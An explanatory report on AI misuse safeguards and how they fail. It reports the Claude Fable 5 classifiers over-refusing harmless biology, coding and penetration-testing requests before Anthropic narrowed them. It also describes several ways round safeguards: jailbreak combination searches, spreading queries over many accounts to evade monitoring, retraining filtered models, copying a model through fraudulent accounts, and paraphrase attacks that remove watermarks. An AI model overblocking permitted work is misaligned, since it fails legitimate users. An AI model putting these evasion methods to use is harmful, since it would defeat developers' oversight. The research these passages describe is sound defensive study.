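The repair starts from a single successful jailbreak. A language model summarises how it works and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then retrains a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, so that it doesn't just block more of everything. The number of imitations matters a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helps only modestly.

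Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using the imitations against six kinds of jailbreak, on three language models. Retraining the classifier worked best. After it had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 99.6 per cent. For unseen variants, such as the same trick in a different code, the rate fell by 93.6 per cent. Retraining raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly, but the researchers measured this with requests from the same collection they had used to train the classifier.

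Filters made of fixed text patterns did nearly as well on similar attacks but much worse on variants. This is consistent with what happened in 2023 when researchers reworded jailbreaks that ChatGPT had blocked.

The benchmark doesn't test attacks designed against the retrained classifier, because the researchers fixed the variants in advance. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. A jailbreak that a few people keep to themselves might stay in use for months before anyone reports it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that tries to shorten this delay by flagging inputs unlike any it has seen. The filter recognised novel attacks with 96 per cent accuracy and learned to block them in two rounds of updating.

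Rapid response should work best against jailbreaks that many people share or rent. A service such as Kriminal has to keep working, so its operators must find another jailbreak each time the developer blocks one. Rapid response should help less against someone who needs the answer to only one dangerous question, because they may get it before the developer notices the jailbreak.

### How long experts take

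The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies said in his talk that this time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, helps explain the increase. Both tests concerned biological misuse, but the tester could use an already public flaw on the earlier system and needed a new jailbreak for the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

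A fortyfold increase in six months is impressive, but it compares two systems on one of the best-defended topics. The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as an unguarded model would. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Even a well-protected model was often much easier to jailbreak on topics other than biology, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

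More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it. This is partly encouraging, because any developer could do the same work, but it also means a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

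The institute argues for strong safeguards because they delay misuse, even though seven hours may not sound like much protection against a determined group. If the best models are hard to misuse when they first gain a dangerous ability, governments and companies can prepare before cheaper, less guarded models catch up. On this view, a safeguard that someone will eventually break can still be useful, provided that governments and companies do prepare.

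### What it costs to break four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is newer and names the models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research and online communities, and combined them into complete attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

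| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker using the same toolkit would probably have to spend at least that much, and might never succeed.

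Experience made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6 per cent of random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's attacks. For Gemini, the figures were about 2 and 46 per cent. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, but did so more reliably.

Protection also varied by topic within a single product. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so xAI may have strengthened its biology safeguards. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier.

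Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have such jailbreaks, even though the table shows zero for both. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to 0.3 per cent of all possible attacks could still work. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean about 300,000 jailbreaks. The automated grader also missed about 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers identified in a sample, so the counts for all four models may be too low.

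More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. The prices they report are therefore best read as the cost of breaking a model without learning from its responses.

FAR.AI has also done red-teaming for Anthropic, whose researchers thank it in the 2026 classifier paper. This connection is a reason for other groups to repeat the comparison, though it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's model did equally well. FAR.AI attributes the gap between models to defences that some developers already use and have described publicly, so developers of the weaker models could copy them.

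### Monitoring across traffic

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search can evade even strong classifiers that judge each message separately, if it can send them hundreds of thousands of queries. Improving these classifiers may not be enough to stop such attacks, so the institute recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many messages.

The queries in an automated search stand out as a series, even if each one looks unremarkable. A monitoring system could look for an account that triggers the classifier unusually often, or for long runs of nearly identical messages. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, someone who sends 2,000 ordinary messages should see about one block. An account with several hundred blocks in 2,000 messages is almost certainly not being used for ordinary requests.

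That account may still belong to a virologist or security tester who triggers the classifier every day. Before banning anyone, the company needs to look at what the messages have in common or have a person review them.

Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts. Suppose someone divides 600,000 queries among 5,000 accounts, about the number of accounts Anthropic says Alibaba-linked operators used. Each account sends only 120 queries, but if the classifier blocks half of them, each account is still blocked 60 times, far more than an ordinary user would be. To stay hidden, the attacker would need many more accounts or a much slower search, and either would raise the cost of breaking the safeguard.

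UK AISI ran its own search on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban, so the experiment shows the limits of a classifier used alone but doesn't establish what an outsider could have achieved. UK AISI shared the results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

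Monitoring also requires a company to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to store all customers' traffic, including businesses', for 30 days. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this carries "real costs" with customers but lets it study jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

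### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 Anthropic tried nearly all of these methods on one model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of organisations that defend computer systems access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

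Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them detected a risky request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic set a wider safety margin than ever before and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of requests in the earlier study, because a session can contain many requests. But if every session had twenty requests, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of requests, about five times the earlier rate.

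Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

#### Complaints and a disputed jailbreak

Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping people develop rival frontier models, and users couldn't see when these were active. The first complaints came from honest users, and Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users can't tell whether the model has failed or a safeguard has limited its answer. Anthropic also warned that false positives might rise as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

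Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that anyone could find. It said he had talked the model out of refusing, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not got past the separate classifiers.

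Both sides could be right, because they defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted getting the model to answer questions it was supposed to refuse, while Anthropic counts a jailbreak only if it gives real help with something dangerous. Anthropic's definition is closer to what matters for safety, but it lets the company decide which jailbreaks count, and outsiders can't tell from a few screenshots whether one meets the definition. Anthropic also says it publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

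#### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

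Anthropic complied but sharply criticized the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

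UK AISI's results support that last argument. If experts can find a universal jailbreak in every system they test, a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would leave no model on the market. A reasonable rule has to depend on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating that harm with other companies.

The case for the government's caution is stronger than the Amazon demonstration alone suggests. The model behind Fable 5 could find flaws that other models could not, and a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique in the demonstration gave no access to the model's special abilities. The order didn't explain the government's concern in detail, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on the account of Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Government testers seem to have agreed with part of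 that account. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the safeguards from before and after the episode and judged both extraordinarily strong.

#### The repair

Anthropic responded with the classifier that now blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

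The repair probably did little to keep this ability from attackers. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so a blocked user may have received much the same answer. Anthropic also did not publish a success rate for variants of the technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, unseen variants succeeded at 6.4 per cent of their original rate after retraining, compared with 0.4 per cent for attacks like the example.

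Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier used for the repair would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common things people do with Claude. Answering a question about a bug in a user's own program involves nearly the same work as finding a flaw in somebody else's, so a classifier can't easily block one and allow the other.

#### Narrowing the margin

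After the return, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers should block and allow. They should block ransomware and other malicious software outright. They should also block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, because a classifier can't verify that the tester has permission. Anthropic plans to keep that block until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. The classifiers should allow fixing known flaws, debugging and analysing malicious software, although some of these requests still fall inside the safety margin. Anthropic also began inviting outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

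A public list helps honest users understand why Claude refused them. Attackers can also use it to learn which tasks to disguise and what to disguise them as. They could have learned much of this by probing, so the list probably helps honest users more than it helps attackers.

In August, Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier to flag fewer harmless questions. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on them, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often. People could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork.

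Anthropic estimates that it released the model weeks or months earlier by starting with a very broad classifier and narrowing it later. This approach also meant that the company's early mistakes were refusals of harmless questions rather than answers to dangerous ones. Anthropic says in the announcement that the narrower classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous requests, but doesn't give a figure for how many the classifier misses.

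Professional biologists gained much less from the change. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model (by then Claude Opus 5), so Fable 5 was unsuitable for drug development. Anthropic plans to offer these users vetted access instead.

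## Where do blocked users go?

Anthropic can count the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, but it can't see what the senders do next. If nearly all of them switch to another company's model, a strict safeguard mostly moves misuse there. Criminologists have measured this kind of displacement for decades, because a better lock on one shop may only lead burglars to break into the shop next door.

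### Displacement in ordinary crime

Displacement is less common than many people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes a place or a product so that a crime becomes harder or riskier to commit. Of the 574 checks for displacement in those evaluations, 26 per cent found some. The opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27 per cent, where crime also fell in places or ways that the project hadn't targeted.

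Researchers usually look for displacement by comparing the project area, a buffer zone around it where displaced offenders would be likely to go, and a similar control area too far away for the project to affect. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 a year to 60 in the project area and by 10 per cent in the control area, but rise from 50 to 55 in the buffer zone. Without the project, the project area would probably have had 90 burglaries and the buffer zone 45. The project area therefore had 30 fewer than expected and the buffer zone 10 more, so a third of the reduction was displaced, leaving a net reduction of 20. In the 13 evaluations where Guerette and Bowers could compare the two effects, displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the reduction in the project area.

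The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, reports an even more lopsided result from a British neighbourhood programme, in which 23 per cent of 383 buffer zones shared in the benefit and only 2 per cent showed displacement. The guide's explanation is that offenders move only when a new crime is worth the effort and risk, and that many know few alternatives. It gives the example of under-age drinkers, who it says are unlikely to find another supplier when the shop known for serving them closes, because most shops refuse and teenagers may not know which ones don't.

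The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating these percentages as a general guide. The reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement, and studies can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or take up a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Researchers don't know where to draw the buffer zone online. A burglar is most likely to try a nearby street, but someone refused by one chatbot can reach any other in seconds, or download a model and leave no record of using it. A similar service that hasn't changed its safeguards would otherwise make a good control, but it is also one of the places where blocked users are likely to go.

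### Police action against denial-of-service sellers

The best online evidence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription costs about $10 to $20 a month and takes almost no skill to use, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

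In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured how these attacks changed after police acted. Their main data came from decoy computers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. They also collected the running attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. They then estimated how many attacks would have occurred each week without police action, given the long-term trend and the usual rise during school holidays.

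In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. When a large hacking forum closed its section for booter advertisements in October 2016, attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks. The takedown of a single large booter, Webstresser, cut attacks by 21 per cent for only three weeks, and attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled.

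The FBI's operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Some sellers seem to have switched to an attack method that the decoy computers couldn't record, so data from the decoys alone would have overstated the operation's success.

Many customers didn't follow their supplier even when it was still in business. After PayPal closed the accounts of vDOS, a leading booter, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a rival, but a small inconvenience can apparently put off a large share of casual users.

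Britain's National Crime Agency tried warning customers instead. For about six months from December 2017, it bought Google advertisements, shown only in the UK, telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. The United States serves as a rough control, since the two countries share a language and much of the same gaming culture. Attacks on British targets began growing again within a few months after the campaign ended.

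A larger operation began in December 2022, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) observed some of the blocked customers directly in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page that the researchers hosted. About 653,000 internet addresses reached it, and a quarter of them tried more than one seized site. At least a quarter of visitors apparently already knew of alternatives, although internet addresses correspond only roughly to people.

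The first wave took down 48 booters, half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, typically within a day and under a similar web address, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been an ordinary Christmas dip. The second wave had no clear effect. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed sellers, which would explain why everyone hit by the second wave returned.

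The old sites lost most of their visitors, but the attacks came back. The two largest booters had survived both waves, and small new ones made up for much of the loss. Vu and colleagues can't tell how many of the original customers found another seller and how many were replaced by new customers, though this makes little difference to victims. The operation seemed to change attitudes, because far fewer forum users than five years earlier described booters as legal or thought police would ignore them.

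Moving between chatbots is probably easier than moving between booters. A booter's customer had to find another criminal website, often one that search engines had removed from their results. A user whom Claude refuses can try a legal product from a well-known company.

### Uncensored models

People can also switch to an uncensored model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count these models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. Some of the criminal chatbots in Lin's 2024 study ran on uncensored models.

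Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models, too many to install and test. But uploaders often state which model they started from and which data they used. Lin and colleagues used this information to build a family tree of 17,104 models. They labelled 1,218 that they knew to be uncensored and trained a neural network to classify the rest by their relations to other models and datasets. For instance, a model made by training an uncensored one on toxic text is probably uncensored too.

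The method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. In a test, 84 of the uncensored models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for 22 ordinary models.

The total overstates the variety of models, since about three quarters are compressed copies that fit on smaller computers. Only about 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, though 25 had more than a million each. Mistral-7B led with nearly 20 million, but its developer released it without any safety mechanism, so nobody had removed refusals from it, and most people who downloaded it probably wanted a base for ordinary software.

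Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran on these models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions from $19.99 a month. It banned role-play involving child abuse, but some users got around the ban by describing an adult who was pretending to be a child. The researchers also found 229 free applications on GitHub, most of them apparently benign.

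On criminal forums, experienced users taught others to build their own replacements for paid services such as WormGPT. Someone who builds one no longer depends on a seller's stolen keys or on a jailbreak that a developer might block.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. When uncensoring a model required some knowledge of its internal workings, producers published about 89 originals a month. After a tool released in late 2025 automated the process, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

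Removing an original model does little once others have copied it. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, but removing those accounts would not remove every copy. One has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, and according to 10a Labs further copies of its models persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had similarly found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting sites. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also keep using it after a takedown, whereas booters had to win back their customers after a seizure.

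10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. The 25 per cent is a rough figure because a language model classified the applications and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

The growth in applications began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared. It coincided with the spread of software that installs a model with a single command. This fits what criminologists say, that people switch more readily when the alternative is easy to reach. Another thousand uncensored models make little difference to someone who can't install one.

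Neither study shows how many users had tried a hosted model first and been refused. Many may have wanted erotic fiction or privacy from the start, and may never have asked Claude or ChatGPT for anything harmful.

### The gap between open and hosted models

What a safeguard on a hosted model achieves depends on how good the alternatives are. Let *h* be the harm a person would do with the hosted model, *o* the harm they would do with the best model that won't refuse them, and *q* the share of blocked users who switch. Blocking then prevents, on average,

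*h* − *qo*

for each person blocked. If *h* is 100, *o* is 60 and half of the blocked users switch, the safeguard prevents 70 units of harm per person. If open-weight models improve until *o* is 90, it prevents 55. Against a group so determined that everyone switches, the figure drops from 40 to 10. (These values are invented.) A safeguard can therefore keep much of its value against casual misuse while losing nearly all of it against serious attackers.

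The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured part of this gap by comparing models on hacking tasks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

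The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate using a broader measure. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

The open-weight models hardly needed uncensoring. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

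UK AISI tracks the gap partly because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. Four months isn't long for a hospital or water company to replace vulnerable software. But the gap may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute's results don't show how soon an open-weight model will match them. A joint British and American assessment later in July found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading closed models.

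The gap also differs by subject. These tests cover hacking, and an open-weight model that is four months behind the best models at hacking could be much further behind in biology, or just as good at writing scam emails. A hosted model's safeguard against writing scam emails probably prevents little, except by discouraging some people from trying.

### Can open-weight safeguards last?

Developers of open-weight models could reduce *o* by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this for material about biological threats. The filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects less when the model can search the web.

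Results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering training data was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, on data that excluded viral proteins.

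The filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and how those proteins fold, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. The decline was concentrated in viruses that infect humans, where a safety filter should have its effect. It also grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

But Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance by training the models on sequences from the missing virus families. The computing time cost only about $80, even for the largest model. Timm and colleagues spent a similar amount, $58, to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although an attacker retraining a model would also need the right sequences and enough skill to train it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) likewise found that further training can quickly recover filtered knowledge in some DNA models.

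The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A protein model needs only examples of the missing sequences, and scientists have published many. A language model trained without text about a weapon has to learn facts and procedures, which takes more text and more training. If this explanation is right, filtering will last longest where the missing material is hard to obtain. For viral proteins, a developer would have to rely more on restricting access to the model, which isn't possible after an open release.

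### False accounts and returning apps

Some blocked users won't accept a substitute and instead find another way to reach the product they want. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, for example, so Chinese customers buy it from resellers who hold accounts elsewhere.

The largest known cases involve AI companies that copy Claude by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, which made it harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The operators Anthropic later linked to Alibaba also had replacement accounts in reserve.

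These are accusations by a competitor, and training on another company's outputs is not misuse in the way that fraud or weapons research is, but it can make misuse easier by narrowing the gap between hosted and open-weight models. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a January 2026 finding that training open-weight models on harmless answers from a safeguarded model closed as much as 71 per cent of their shortfall in harmful capability. A classifier that looks for dangerous answers would not normally block harmless ones, so developers have to detect the copying from the pattern of requests.

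Sellers of "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image, also return after removal. These apps depend on advertising and app stores to reach customers, much as booters depended on search engines and forums. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued the company behind the app CrushAI, which had kept placing advertisements even though Meta repeatedly removed them. Meta said such advertisers use inoffensive pictures to get past its nudity detector and quickly register new web addresses when it blocks old ones.

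Removal may still reduce the harm. A teenager who would never have searched for a nudify app might use one on a classmate after seeing an advertisement. If so, each week without advertisements prevents some abuse, even though the seller comes back. The booters that lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors give some reason to expect this, but their customers soon resumed their attacks through other sellers. A platform that counts only the apps it removed therefore can't tell whether fewer people are making the images.

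### Honest users who leave

Safeguards also push away people with legitimate work. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models built for professional tasks that often trigger refusals, including programming, medical advice and offensive cybersecurity (attacking systems to test them). Some came from companies such as WhiteRabbitNeo, which publishes models for security work and runs a website based on them. Criminals can use these models too, and Lin and colleagues found people discussing them on underground forums.

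The security researchers who complained about Fable 5 have a reason to consider such alternatives. Their job includes analysing malicious code, and a model that stops halfway through is of little use during a break-in. Nobody has measured how many of them switch, and some could do so for price or privacy instead, since the alternative runs on a company's own computers for less than half the cost.

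Security can suffer when blocked defenders leave. A defender who moves to the best open-weight model may be working with hacking abilities four to seven months behind those available to an attacker who gets past a hosted model's safeguards. The developer also loses the users most likely to notice and report flaws in its product.

Developers have responded by offering access to vetted users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected defenders, and in February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals who verify their identity. Most honest people can pass vetting by showing a document, which is less burdensome than the test it replaces.

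Vetting works best for established organisations. A freelance bug hunter or a student in a country the developer doesn't serve may have no employer to vouch for them, and a free uncensored model is most attractive to people like these. Vetting also raises the value of a stolen account. If resellers can get $4 for a key to the ordinary version of Claude, they could presumably charge much more for one that belongs to a trusted security company. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring users after vetting them.

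## Why do watermarks and AI-text detectors lose their hold?

Watermarks and AI-text detectors have to work after an essay or a picture has left the developer's system, when anyone can alter it in private. Refusals, classifiers and account bans act earlier, while someone is using the model. AI companies still use watermarks widely now, partly because European law has required them to mark their output since August 2026.

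### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this freedom to hide a signal. Before each new token, their program does three things:

1. It turns the previous token into a number, using a fixed rule that the company can keep secret.
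2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always gives the same split.
3. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then chooses as usual.

A typical boost multiplies the odds of a green token by about seven. If many tokens fit equally well and a quarter of them are green, the chance of a green one rises from 25 to 71 per cent. When only one token fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing.

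Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Let *T* be the number of tokens in a passage, *G* the number of green ones and *γ* the share of the vocabulary that is green. The detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the usual size of chance variation. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, it caught 98.4 per cent of 200-token watermarked passages.

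Suppose *γ* is 0.25 and a passage has 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A human writer would use about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A passage with 110 has a *z* of 9.8, far above the threshold. If another model then rewords the passage and only a quarter of the 60 extra green tokens remain, the count drops to 65 and *z* to 2.4, so the detector misses it.

Some of the signal remains, and because *z* grows with the square root of the length, a passage of about 530 tokens with the same weakened signal would reach 4 again. The detector might therefore flag a reworded essay but miss a reworded social media post. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 would catch the short passage too, but the detector would then flag about 8 in every 1,000 human texts.

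Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long passage to remove the watermark. That is tedious by hand, but another language model can reword the whole passage in seconds.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a related method, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When two words fit about equally well, Claude chooses between them using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The mark is also weak in code, factual passages and human writing that Claude has only proofread, because Claude has few free choices there. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that six older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes certain settings.

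Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, with a published method that needs no key. It detected no watermark in any of ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's word choices that did not appear in two other Claude models, which were believed to be unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, and had refused some versions of the question more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the audit's own rules. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation for Fable's shift.

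Keeping a watermark's details secret hinders people who want to copy the mark, but also anyone who wants to check that a company is marking its output. Secrecy does little to stop someone who rewrites the text, since they don't need to know whether it has a mark.

### The impossibility argument

Better watermark design can't fully solve the problem of rewriting. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker can almost always remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the output, even without knowing the key or which watermark the company uses.

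The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn the original into almost any other good answer.

The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text no longer depends on where it started, so it no longer depends on the watermark's secret key either. The detector will then flag it only as often as it flags text unrelated to the model, which is its false-positive rate. If that rate is 1 per cent, the attacker succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. A company can't solve this by accepting more false positives, because the detector would then flag too many innocent people's writing to be useful.

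An attacker who rewrites text to remove a watermark doesn't have to preserve its meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The attack is more limited when someone needs one particular message, because fewer versions are acceptable. But this limits the watermark too, since a model can't hide a signal in its choice of answer when a question has only one right answer.

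Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama 2 with three watermarks. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for one watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for another and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals and rated the originals only slightly better, with an average score of about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The second assumption is harder to check. If good answers form separate clusters that small changes can't connect, the attacker would stay in one cluster and part of the mark could survive. The number of rounds also matters, since a student couldn't use an attack that needed millions of them. Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to move towards attackers as models improve, because better models judge quality better.

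The theorem applies to "strong" watermarks, meaning those that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without clearly damaging the output. Weak watermarks, which resist only certain changes, remain possible and can identify text that someone has copied and pasted or lightly edited. Zhang and colleagues say weak marks can still help keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder. How much harder depends on the tools people have for removing the marks.

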